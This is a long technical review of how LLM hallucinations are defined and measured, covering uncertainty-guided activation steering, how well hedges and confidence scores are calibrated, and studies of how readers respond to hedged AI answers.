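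The audit favours the definition based on confidence, mainly because a wrong answer stated flatly gives the reader no cue to check it and so does more harm than one that admits doubt. In its survey of 24 first authors of hallucination papers, 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty. This is weaker support than it looks, because a researcher who counts every wrong claim as a hallucination can also agree that "I don't know" is not one.

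Yona and colleagues reach the same definition by a longer argument. They first claim that models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, and much less by learning to recognise which facts they lack. A model's confidence helps predict its errors, but right and wrong answers overlap too much in confidence for any cut-off to separate them. Removing nearly all errors therefore means withholding many right answers too, a loss they call the "utility tax".

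In a simulation, a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71 must withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5% by abstaining. At an AUROC of 0.85, near the top of what published methods achieve on short factual questions, it must still withhold about 28%. That share falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95. Leading models show a similar tradeoff on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most of them seldom decline and make many errors, and those that make fewer errors do so by declining often and giving fewer right answers.

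Hedging can avoid this loss of right answers. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. A model that must avoid errors has to withhold all 100, including the 60 right ones, while a model that hedges can give all 100 with a warning. Hedging then removes all 40 hallucinations if only confident errors count as hallucinations, but none if every error counts. Yona's team argues that counting only confident errors gives developers a goal they can reach, because it requires a model only to gauge how sure it is, not to determine whether it is right.

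One reason to count every wrong claim, hedged or not, is that the hedge is easily lost after the model answers. "Maybe Bournemouth" is still wrong if the city is Swindon, but a reader may remember only the name, and a program that extracts the city for a table will drop the "maybe". Counting all errors also requires fewer judgements, because a marker has to decide only whether the answer matches an accepted one. Counting confident errors also requires a score for the wording and a cut-off, and the problems with MUC's starting rate show how much the results can depend on those choices.

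Another objection is that a developer could satisfy the confidence definition without improving the model. A model that began every answer with "I'm not sure, but" would produce no confident hallucinations, yet make as many errors as before. Yona and colleagues accept this and respond that hedges must track the model's own uncertainty on each question. That requirement is sensible, but it means a fall in confident errors must be reported with evidence that right answers did not become equally hedged.

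Yona's team also replies to two objections to its wider programme. The first is that work on hedging could slow work on making models more accurate. The team sees the two as complementary, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will state it without a hedge, and only better knowledge can fix that. The second is that models may already contain a clear internal signal of truth that researchers haven't learned to read. Such a signal would shrink the utility tax and make it realistic to aim for very few errors of any kind. The team doubts that one exists for rare facts, partly because probes trained to detect truth in one setting often fail in another. That evidence is about current probes, so the question remains open.

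The choice of definition matters less for MUC than the two headline figures suggest. In the NQ-Open example, both definitions count the net drop of 75 wrong answers, and they differ only on the 65 errors that remained but were hedged. Across all four models and three collections, such hedged errors make up 46% of the reduction in confident hallucinations. Even if every error counts, MUC keeps credit for the other 54%, though abstentions replaced those errors and some right answers were lost too.

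Both figures are worth reporting. Nearly half of the errors counted as removed in the 30% figure are still there in more cautious wording. The 16% figure is calculated by counting those hedged errors the same as confident ones, even though the hedging could lead a reader to check.

The experiments in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* don't settle the matter, because they mostly leave out hedged guesses, the kind of answer in dispute. The paper's definition of expressed uncertainty includes guesses such as "I am not sure but maybe". But under the formal definitions used in the experiments, an answer expresses uncertainty only if the model refuses or gives a confidence score of zero. A wrong answer of "maybe Bournemouth" with 40% confidence would therefore count as a hallucination.

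The labels also apply to questions instead of single answers. Kim and colleagues put each question to a model in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and decoding settings. If the model never gets the question right but expresses uncertainty under at least one of these conditions, they label the question as expressed uncertainty. A user who asked it in the original wording may have received a wrong answer with no cue to check it, which is the harm that motivates their definition. With instructions that asked only for an answer, 2% of the questions that models got wrong had this label. Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain raised the share to 32%. Almost all of the increase came from persistent confident errors, which fell from 36% to 4%.

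Those figures do show that a model can have doubts about the errors MUC tries to catch without expressing them under the default wording. When invited to admit ignorance, a model did so at least once for nearly nine in ten of the questions that it answered wrongly under every answer-only condition. That is an easy threshold to meet, since one admission among many attempts is enough.

Most of the remaining wrong answers, 62% to 64% of the total, were on questions that the model answered correctly under some other condition. The paper calls these semantic illusions, after the finding that people who know the story of Noah will still answer when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. The right answer was usually rare. For the median question of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B gave it in response to 13% of the paraphrases. MUC makes the wrong answer more doubtful or removes it, but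 doesn't search for the right one, even when the model could have given it to a differently worded question.

### Independent tests and newer models

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published an attempt to reproduce MUC's error rates, although Ji and colleagues have released their code. The four models they tested all date from 2024, and three are small. The size of MUC's effect on a current model's answers is unknown.

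*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* is again the nearest thing to a second test. It evaluates 14 methods, including Ji's, on Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. The researchers asked the developers of each method to run the experiments, so it isn't an independent replication. It also combines the results for Ji's method with those for one other, classing both as methods that read uncertainty from the wording. Together, these two were the best of the uncertainty-based methods at flagging questions where the model admits ignorance. They were the worst at flagging persistent confident errors, which is unsurprising because such errors contain no doubtful wording.

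Seven detectors based on uncertainty had a related weakness. On average, they gave higher hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty (0.61) than to persistent errors (0.54) or semantic illusions (0.43), although the spread between detectors was about 0.2. This should harm MUC less than a method that blocks or rewrites whatever it flags, because MUC will hardly steer an answer that already expresses strong doubt, even if it flags that answer.

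The paper's test of mitigation is even less informative about MUC. It counts only wrong answers that a method turns into right ones, so a method that hedged every error would score zero. MUC was never meant to fix wrong answers, and the fall in correct answers in all four models suggests that it rarely does.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* tests a newer model, Qwen3-4B. Strengthening a few internal features made the model hedge or abstain in logic stories where it had been wrongly certain. The study reports no error rates on factual questions, so it is better evidence that steering increases hedging than that it reduces hallucinations. Its examples also show that steering can change the model's judgement as well as its tone. Asked whether someone could chop a carrot with a sword, the model originally replied that this was "certainly possible", but with the features strengthened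 it called the idea "an unusual and impractical scenario". A judge who scored only the level of doubt could miss this change. The researchers ran the model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and they cite work in which such reasoning reduced overconfidence, so a reasoning model might make fewer confident errors for steering to hedge.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) steer in the opposite direction, toward greater confidence, in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*. They compute how a small change in each layer's activations would affect a score for the model's confidence in its answer, then move the activations in the direction that raises the score, which can lead the model to a different answer. They report more accurate answers across a range of reasoning tasks. Here "reducing hallucination" means getting more answers right,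 which fits the definition that counts every error. The result doesn't show that MUC works, since MUC is supposed to change only how the model words its answer. It also may not carry over to trivia, because a model can sometimes reason its way to a better answer in a maths problem but can't recall a city's name it never learned, however confident it is made.

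## What does steering do to the quality and usefulness of answers?

Steering can make a correct answer longer, vaguer or harder to interpret, but error rates don't measure these changes. In Ji and colleagues' example about Manhattan's third river, the unsteered model replies in seven words that it is the Harlem River.

At an α of 0.14, the answer grows to 39 words. The model says it is uncertain about the third river, offers "some information", states that the Harlem is the third river, and adds that "it is sometimes considered a strait". This is a muddled hedge. It starts by doubting the name, then gives the name as plain fact, then raises a different doubt about whether the Harlem counts as a river. (It is a tidal strait, but so is the East River, and neither fact affects the answer.)

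At 0.70, the model drops the remark about the strait. It expresses uncertainty about the third river, then lists all three. This hedge is cleaner, but the answer is still four times as long as the original. "Probably the Harlem River" would have expressed the same uncertainty in four words. At 1.4, the model outputs a statement that it can't verify the river's name and no longer gives the correct answer.

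Ji and colleagues don't name the model in this example, so it is unclear whether MUC could steer it hard enough to cause the abstention. The α of 1.4 used here exceeds the main experiment's caps for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral, but not those for the other two models.

The correctness scores would miss most of this change. The first three answers all name the Harlem, so all three should count as correct.

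### How correct answers are lost

Every model gave slightly fewer correct answers with MUC. Ji and colleagues attribute the loss to noise in semantic entropy, which makes the method steer the model on questions it would have answered correctly. Their example is the 2013 Grand National question, where steering turned a correct answer into a refusal.

All four printed sample answers name Auroras Encore, but two say that Daryl Jacob rode the horse and two correctly say that Ryan Mania did. That disagreement alone puts the two pairs in separate groups.

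The semantic entropy for this question was 1.83. With ten samples, the only split that gives this value is one group of three answers, one group of two and five answers on their own.

H = −0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 5 × 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.36 + 0.32 + 1.15 = 1.83

The method therefore counted seven different meanings. If the six unprinted samples also named Auroras Encore, grouping the answers only by horse would have given an entropy of 0, and MUC would not have changed the answer.

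This is only partly noise. The model's uncertainty about who rode the horse was real, but the user hadn't asked about the jockey. An ideal answer would name the horse without hedging, and either hedge the jockey's name or leave it out. MUC can't do this because it computes one uncertainty score for the whole answer and steers every token by the same amount.

Incomplete answers can also inflate the entropy. Ji and colleagues asked a model when McDonald's sold 1 million burgers, and two of the ten samples broke off before giving a date. Each of these formed its own group. Without those two, the entropy would have been 0.97 instead of 1.42.

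Both problems look fixable. The prompt for ordinary answers sets no length limit, which makes extra details more likely. Asking for only the name or date, or extracting it before grouping, would probably prevent many false alarms. Ji and colleagues don't test either change.

Other lost answers may have been lucky guesses. If a model names the right horse in four samples out of ten and other horses in the rest, it is uncertain and a hedge is appropriate, though abstaining still loses the correct answer. Ji and colleagues don't report how many of the lost answers were false alarms and how many were guesses. They note that the steering strength changes the balance between wrong answers avoided and correct ones lost, and that the best balance depends on the application.

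### Strong steering and broken text

Steering can also damage the text itself. When Itai and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B towards abstention, they flagged every setting in which more than 10% of responses collapsed, for example by repeating the same token. They excluded the early layers from their analysis because so many settings there were flagged. They tried strengths from 2 to 32 and based their main results on 16, which changed abstention the most with little collapse. Their judge didn't assess fluency or correctness, so they could have missed milder damage.

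The most detailed evidence on text quality comes from research on summarisation. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families as they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading difficulty, at strengths from −5 to 5. They measured quality by how predictable and repetitive the text was and how closely it matched reference summaries.

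Steering Llama 8B for sentiment changed the tone with little loss of quality up to a strength of about 1.5. Above 2, quality fell substantially in every model. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events missing from the source, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the steering direction. Larger models lost less quality than smaller ones.

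Steering sentiment produced invented facts much more often than steering reading difficulty did, probably because sentiment depends more on a text's content. Hedging is mostly a matter of style, so steering it may produce fewer invented facts. But the claim in the Grand National refusal that the model lacked real-time data resembles the first stage of damage, in which the model makes false statements that fit the doubtful tone. We can't tell from one example how often this happens.

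The strengths in these studies aren't directly comparable. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, a strength of 1 adds the full difference between the two group averages. Ji and colleagues and Itai and colleagues use vectors of length 1, so if the averages are 5 apart, a strength of 2 in *Beyond Multiple Choice* equals an α of 10 in their studies. An operator therefore can't infer a safe α for hedging from the strength at which summaries break down.

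*Beyond Multiple Choice* also tests a gentler form of steering. Before each token, the method checks whether the activations are already past the average for the desired behaviour, and skips steering if they are. Skipping reduced the damage but also weakened the effect. MUC decides once per question and then steers every token, including those that give the answer. A token-by-token rule might let a model write "I'm not certain, but" and then give the answer unsteered, though the summary study didn't test hedging.

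Ji and colleagues don't report fluency, repetition, answer length or performance on other tasks, and no human readers rated the steered answers. Severe collapse into repetition was probably rare, because such replies would normally count as wrong and the error rate fell in every model. Muddled hedges and false excuses could still be common.

Steering may reduce general ability only slightly. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cites an earlier test in which moderate steering lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, by a couple of percentage points. MUC might reduce ability less on average because it leaves unflagged answers unchanged. Possible side effects on safety need a separate check, because Itai and colleagues found that steering along their missing-knowledge direction also changed how often the model refused requests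 on safety grounds.

### Uneven effects across questions and models

A vector that works on average can still fail or have the opposite effect on individual questions. Braun measured how often this happens in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. One set tests whether the model chooses $10 now over $100 in a week. For each behaviour, Braun built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

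Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% between behaviours, and a vector unrelated to the behaviour would produce roughly 50%. A small change in probability doesn't necessarily change the model's choice, so steering would have reversed the model's answer on a smaller share of questions.

Two properties of the activations predicted which behaviours were easy to steer. The first was agreement between examples. Each training question gives its own difference between the activations for the two answers, and steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions. The second was how well the steering direction separated the two groups of activations. Braun measures this by projecting every activation onto the steering direction and computing

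d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √((variance₁ + variance₂) / 2)

If the two groups average 1 and −1 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

Better training examples didn't solve the problem. Braun built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but they were about equally effective overall and tended to work poorly on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation for some behaviours.

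Expressed doubt may be one of the easier behaviors to steer. Ji and colleagues found separate clusters, which is a good sign by Braun's second measure, but a weak one because the questions came from the two ends of the scale. They report only average verbal uncertainty, which can rise even if steering makes a minority of answers more assertive. The share of answers that became less hedged would show whether this happened.

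Results can also fail to carry over to other models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the model's final prediction with that of an earlier layer. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, it raised the accuracy of the first 7B Llama model from 26% to 32%, left Llama 3 8B at 32%, and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%.

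Another method, function vectors, condenses the examples in a prompt into a vector that replaces them. Even with the best settings for each case, these vectors reached 90% of the accuracy of a five-example prompt in only 52% of model-task combinations. With default settings, they did so in 20%.

None of the three methods uses a hedging direction, so these failures aren't direct evidence against MUC. Ji and colleagues also found the same general pattern in four models from three families. But DoLa did well in its original tests, which covered only the first Llama family. An operator who wants to steer hedging in a newer model should first test the steering on that model.

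### Do hedges help readers?

A hedge is useful only if it changes what the reader does. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley tested this with 210 people in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), using a puzzle rather than factual questions. One person sees the target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place, but only the AI sees the available pieces. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one.

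Participants read recordings of these exchanges and said whether they would accept the AI's latest placement or step in. About 36% of the placements were correct. Each participant saw one of five versions, which differed in what the AI said or whether the participant could see the AI's board.

| Version | Wrong placements accepted | Right placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
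| Message describes the chosen piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, plus hedges only on wrong placements | 36% | 74% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 30% | 65% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. Describing the piece helped, and adding hedges helped further. The researchers used the correct solutions to hedge about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. Participants accepted 34% of the hedged placements, down from 59% when the same placements had only a description.

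Part of that drop may reflect general caution. Acceptance of wrong placements without a hedge also fell, from 51% to 37%, perhaps because participants had seen the AI hedge earlier. A third of people were still willing to accept the error even when the hedge was perfectly placed. A count of confident hallucinations leaves out hedged errors, though some readers will still believe them.

A real system has to add hedges without information about which answers are wrong. In the fourth version, the researchers therefore added one whenever the model's stated beliefs about the pieces were spread widely enough. This hedged 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the right ones fell from 87% to 49%, but this is a rough estimate from only 13 placements, and the researchers didn't test it for significance. Acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance.

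Of every 100 placements, about 64 would be wrong. With perfectly placed hedges, people would accept about 13 fewer wrong placements and about 2 fewer right ones than with descriptions alone. With the model's own hedges, they would accept about 4 fewer wrong ones and about 7 fewer right ones, so these hedges are worse than none if accepting a wrong placement is as bad as rejecting a right one.

MUC should do better than that, because the puzzle model's uncertainty was unusually poor at predicting its errors. Of the placements it hedged, 69% were wrong, barely more than the 64% expected from hedging at random. MUC's detector separates wrong answers from others considerably better on TriviaQA and PopQA, but it is much weaker on NQ-Open, especially with probes. Some correct answers also become more hedged. The average verbal uncertainty of correct answers rose from 0.17 to 0.24 in Llama-3.1-8B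 on NQ-Open, and from 0.07 to 0.15 in Mistral on PopQA. Ji and colleagues argue that this isn't necessarily a fault, since a model can be unsure of an answer that happens to be right, but a reader may still reject a correct answer because it is hedged.

The puzzle results may not carry over to factual questions. People giving puzzle instructions know which piece they want, so they can compare it with the AI's description. Someone who asks which horse won a race usually can't judge the answer without looking it up. The participants also rated recordings, with nothing at stake. The researchers wrote the hedges, and steered hedges can be much less clear, as the Manhattan answer at 0.14 shows.

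Earlier experiments that Poelitz and colleagues review suggest that a warning's usefulness also depends on what readers can do with it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) found that wording such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in a language model's answers and less likely to accept them. When Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed people an AI's confidence scores, people relied more on its high-confidence recommendations. Their decisions didn't improve, however, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure. A hedge on a trivia answer may therefore help someone who can check another source but do little for someone who has to guess.

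## Do steered hedges match the chance of being right?

MUC brings a model's wording closer to its semantic uncertainty, but nobody has shown that the resulting hedges match how often the answers are right. Ji and colleagues do not report MUC's calibration error. Their alignment measures compare how doubtful the model's answers sound with how much those answers vary, and neither depends on whether the answers are correct.

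### What MUC aligns

The table gives averages over TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA before and after steering. A disagreement is a question where one of the two uncertainties is above its cut-off and the other is below.

| | Correlation of verbal and semantic uncertainty | Disagreements (% of questions) | Verbal uncertainty, incorrect responses | Verbal uncertainty, correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
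| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 → 0.55 | 35.8 → 28.3 | 0.49 → 0.61 | 0.17 → 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 → 0.60 | 41.7 → 21.7 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.06 → 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 → 0.39 | 39.5 → 32.6 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.17 → 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.60 → 0.76 | 16.9 → 12.3 | 0.35 → 0.44 | 0.10 → 0.11 |

(For Mistral's incorrect responses, the paper prints averages of 0.20 and 0.50, but its figures for the three collections average 0.24 and 0.48.)

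Alignment improved in all four models, most in Mistral and least in Qwen. Disagreements fell by 48% in Mistral and by 17% to 27% in the other models. Ji and colleagues summarise this as a 28.4% improvement, which matches the average relative fall in disagreements.

Part of the improvement doesn't depend on the hedging direction. When Ji and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with random vectors on NQ-Open, disagreements fell from 35.1% to 26.7%. The hedging direction reduced them to 18.9%, about twice as large a drop. The correlation is better evidence for the hedging direction, which raised it from 0.38 to 0.69, while random vectors raised it only to 0.45. On TriviaQA, neither kind of vector changed Llama's disagreements much.

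Abstentions also raise the correlation between verbal and semantic uncertainty. When a model's answers to a question vary widely, its semantic uncertainty is high. If steering makes it say "I don't know", its verbal uncertainty becomes 1, so the two measures are close even though the model has not hedged an answer.

The same problem affects the comparison of incorrect and correct responses. Suppose that refusals count as incorrect responses with a verbal uncertainty of 1, which the paper leaves unclear. On PopQA, Mistral's incorrect responses rose from 0.30 to 0.64 while its refusals rose from 15.4% to 43.6% of questions. Taking the refusals out leaves the wrong answers themselves at

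before: (0.30 × 73.6 − 15.4) / 58.2 ≈ 0.11

after: (0.64 × 76.1 − 43.6) / 32.5 ≈ 0.16

Nearly all of the rise would then come from refusals. Across all models and collections, the same calculation gives an average rise from about 0.25 to 0.29 for wrong answers, while the published figures imply a rise from 0.40 to 0.53. The true rise could be anywhere between these, depending on how Ji and colleagues counted refusals. They could settle this by publishing separate scores for wrong answers and refusals.

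### Faithful wording can still be badly calibrated

Even if the wording matched semantic uncertainty perfectly, it would be faithful to the model's own uncertainty without being calibrated to the chance of being right. If the model repeats the same error every time, MUC leaves that error worded assertively, as in the example of a third divided by a half.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked a model each question 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if every new answer meant the same as the main one. They tested how well several signals separate each type of error from correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.52 on self-consistent errors, barely better than chance. For the other three models, the AUROC on self-consistent errors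 was between 0.44 and 0.45. MUC samples at a temperature of 1, which would expose variation behind some, but not all, of these errors.

Larger models may not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which MUC can't hedge, would then make up a larger share of a bigger model's errors.

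Reasoning before answering may add to this. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent across samples. It also cites an experiment by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 answered a set of hard science questions and was wrong 48% of the time when over 80% of its samples agreed. The effect may differ for trivia, since reasoning makes less difference when the model lacks the fact it needs.

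A better detector wouldn't be enough to make MUC hedge self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Adding a second model's activations to a probe raised its AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent TriviaQA errors from 0.79 to 0.85. MUC could use such a probe to flag more errors, but with a semantic uncertainty of 0, α would still be 0, so the answer wouldn't change.

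Another obstacle to calibration is that normalised semantic entropy runs from 0 to 1 but isn't a probability of being wrong. Suppose ten samples split evenly between Bournemouth and Swindon. Their entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, which normalises to 0.30 when divided by ln 10. Wording with a verbal uncertainty of 0.30 leaves a listener 70% confident in Bournemouth, although at most half of the samples can be right. Ten different answers give an uncertainty of 1, which implies no confidence in an answer that the model gave once in ten samples. To aim for calibration, a method would first have to learn how often answers at each level of entropy are right.

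MUC may still improve calibration somewhat, because it makes overconfident models hedge more. Ji and colleagues' averages allow a rough check for Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Open. Before steering, a listener's average confidence in the attempted answers would have been 74–81%, depending on whether the uncertainty scores include refusals, but only 56% of those answers were right. After steering, average confidence would be 64–75%, with 59% right. Average overconfidence therefore fell from about 18–25 percentage points to about 5–16. These figures are only lower limits on the ECE, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

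Using probes improved alignment without reducing errors much. On TriviaQA, the version of MUC that predicts both uncertainties with probes reached a correlation of 0.86 and cut disagreements to 13.5%, compared with 0.63 and 21.4% for the sampling version, but it left almost all the confident hallucinations in place. One explanation is that Ji and colleagues compared the wording with the probes' predictions instead of the sampled entropy. If so, the high correlation means only that the wording followed a poor estimate.

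### Separate signals for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar aim directly for calibration by steering a numerical confidence score towards the probability that the model will solve a problem. Their method therefore needs an estimate of that probability from inside the model.

Miao and Ungar have the model solve each problem 50 times and record the share of correct solutions. A linear probe then learns to predict that share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The prompt doesn't mention confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's average readings for correct and incorrect answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart. Across bins of questions, the readings had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy.

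Miao and Ungar describe this as the model "knowing" when it is likely to be wrong. A more cautious reading is that a trained probe can predict success from the model's activations. The probe may mostly detect how hard a problem looks, which would be enough to calibrate scores across problems but wouldn't be evidence that the model evaluates its own answer.

A second probe predicts the confidence the model states when asked to rate itself without solving the problem. This probe explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions, while the first explained 55% of the variation in accuracy. The two probes' directions are almost at right angles.

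Two directions can be at right angles even if the larger sets of directions that carry the same information overlap. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, then removed each set in turn from the activations. Without the accuracy directions, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its original R², a measure of how much variation it explains. Without the confidence directions, a probe for accuracy kept 72% to 96%. These results suggest that the two quantities are largely, but not completely, separate.

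The difference-in-means directions for confidence and accuracy were strongly opposed when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, but weakly aligned (cosine up to 0.26) when the model only rated its confidence. Miao and Ungar call this reversal the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model's effort on a hard problem registers as engagement, which raises its stated confidence.

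Their set-up doesn't fit that explanation well. Under the joint prompt, the model has to give its rating before its solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before it has produced either. Asking for a solution seems to be enough to reverse the relation, without any written reasoning. The result is still a reason for caution about MUC, because its hedges appear in the same output as the answer. Miao and Ungar found that stronger confidence steering under the joint prompt also made the model's solutions less accurate.

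### Steering a score to expected accuracy

To avoid this interference, Miao and Ungar separate rating confidence from solving the question. In the first stage, the accuracy probe predicts from the question how often the model will solve it. They rescale these predictions on validation questions so that, for example, the model is right about 40% of the time when the probe predicts 40%. The rescaled prediction becomes the target for stated confidence.

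In the second stage, they use the measured response curve to find the steering strength that produces this target on average, and steer the model at that strength while it rates its confidence. They take the mean of 50 steered ratings as the final score. The model then solves the problem another 50 times without steering, and they compare the score with the share of correct solutions.

Miao and Ungar's main baseline is *SteerConf* (2025), a prompting method by Zhou and colleagues. It prompts the model for an answer and a confidence score under five instructions, from very cautious to very confident, then combines the average score with measures of how consistent the scores and answers are. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which tests the same baseline, reprints the instructions. The most cautious one tells the model to "tend to give low confidence on almost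 all of the answers". Several of the prompts Miao and Ungar use to build their steering vector contain nearly identical wording, so the two methods use some of the same cues in different ways.

| ECE on MATH (%) | Unsteered score | *SteerConf* | Two-stage steering | Unsteered ÷ steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 | 3.4 |

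MATH is a collection of competition mathematics problems. The paper reports a four- to sevenfold improvement, but its numbers give ratios from 3.4 to 10.6. In all three models, the steered scores are much better calibrated than the unsteered ones.

SteerConf is a weak baseline here. It tripled Llama's ECE compared with no steering, and it gave a worse Brier score than no steering in all three models. The models appear to be base versions, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so a method that relies on instructions is at a disadvantage.

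A low ECE can also hide errors on individual questions, because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out. The average absolute difference between the steered score and the model's accuracy on a question was 9–12 percentage points, down from 20–40. For Llama, it was 10.5 points even though the ECE was 3.7.

Miao and Ungar don't report the probe's own ECE, which is the most useful comparison missing from their results. The first stage already corrects the probe's estimate to match accuracy on held-out questions, and an operator could show that estimate to the user without steering. Steering can at best make the model repeat the estimate, and it may add error when the model's response to α on a question differs from the average. The results therefore show that steering can transfer a calibrated estimate into the model's output, but not that steering improves on the estimate.

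The method may also be harder to apply to the instruction-tuned models that people use. Vectors from the base models change these models' confidence, but not always smoothly. In the instruction-tuned Llama, average confidence was 88% without steering and 86% at an α of −0.25, then dropped to 39% at −0.5. Reaching 60% confidence would require an α in the narrow range where confidence changes fastest, so small errors in α would have large effects.

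### Why a calibrated score is not a calibrated hedge

These results don't show that steered hedges in short answers are calibrated, partly because the score describes the question and not a particular answer. If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, a perfectly accurate score is 60% for both the 30 correct solutions and the 20 wrong ones. But a hedge should reflect the chance that the answer it accompanies is right. If the model answers "Bournemouth" in one attempt and "Swindon" in the next, the two answers may deserve different amounts of doubt.

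We can compare a stated confidence of "60" directly with a success rate of 60%, but a judge or reader must first convert "I think" into a number. Averaging 50 ratings can also produce a score of 60 even if the model never writes 60, for example when it writes 90 in half of the attempts and 30 in the other half. A user sees only one hedge per answer, so the average could be well calibrated even if the individual hedges are not.

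The calibration results also come only from maths problems. Miao and Ungar show they can shift the model's stated confidence on TriviaQA, but they report no ECE for the steered scores there. For factual questions, the probe would have to predict whether the model can recall a fact, which may depend on different information from whether it can solve a maths problem.

An operator could still combine the two approaches. The model would answer without steering, a probe would estimate the chance that this answer is right, and the estimate would set the target for a hedge. The operator would have to measure how the wording responds to α and also check the hedges against correct answers. Miao and Ungar do the second check only for numbers.

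### What stated confidence reflects

Steering confidence towards accuracy is easier to interpret if we know what unsteered confidence represents. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined when a model computes its confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B a TriviaQA question with the model's own answer and asked it to choose a confidence category. The model might compute its confidence only when it reaches the request, or it might compute it as soon as it finishes the answer and retrieve it later.

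The evidence favours retrieval. Steering the activations at the line break just after the answer changed the later rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final token before the rating also changed it, but mainly in layers 30 to 35. Replacing the line break's activations with those from a low-confidence question lowered the rating, even though the question and answer stayed the same. With a shorter prompt, blocking the final token's direct access to the question and answer had no more effect than blocking its access to an irrelevant token, but blocking its access to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings.

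The stored confidence contains more than the probability of the words in the answer. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations just after the answer explained 38%. But stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the average word probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

Steering at the last token before the answer didn't affect the later rating, which suggests that the model forms much of its evaluation only once the answer exists. An opening hedge such as "I'm not certain, but" would come too early to draw on that part of the evaluation, while a hedge at the end of the sentence could. Nobody has tested whether closing hedges are better calibrated. Kumaran and colleagues made sure that none of the answers contained hedging words, so their findings concern requested ratings and may not extend to spontaneous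 hedges.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked what these ratings predict. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to give it to an imaginary user or to abstain. The first stage didn't mention this choice. For each set of ratings, Kumaran computed

gap = AUROC for the later choice − AUROC for correctness

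A positive gap means that confidence is a better predictor of whether the model will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is right. The average gap was 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, questions and prompt. It was about as large in models that reason before answering as in those that don't. The gap was close to zero for the probabilities of the answers themselves.

Stated confidence could predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it contained only information about correctness. For example, if a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 60%, confidence predicts abstention perfectly but correctness imperfectly. To test whether confidence contains anything else, Kumaran removed the part of it that answer probabilities could predict. In the models that don't reason first, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its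 median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. This is good evidence that confidence ratings contain something unrelated to correctness. Calling it "commitment" goes a little beyond that evidence, because the model gives both the rating and the later choice in response to the same answer, and a general caution about certain topics could affect both.

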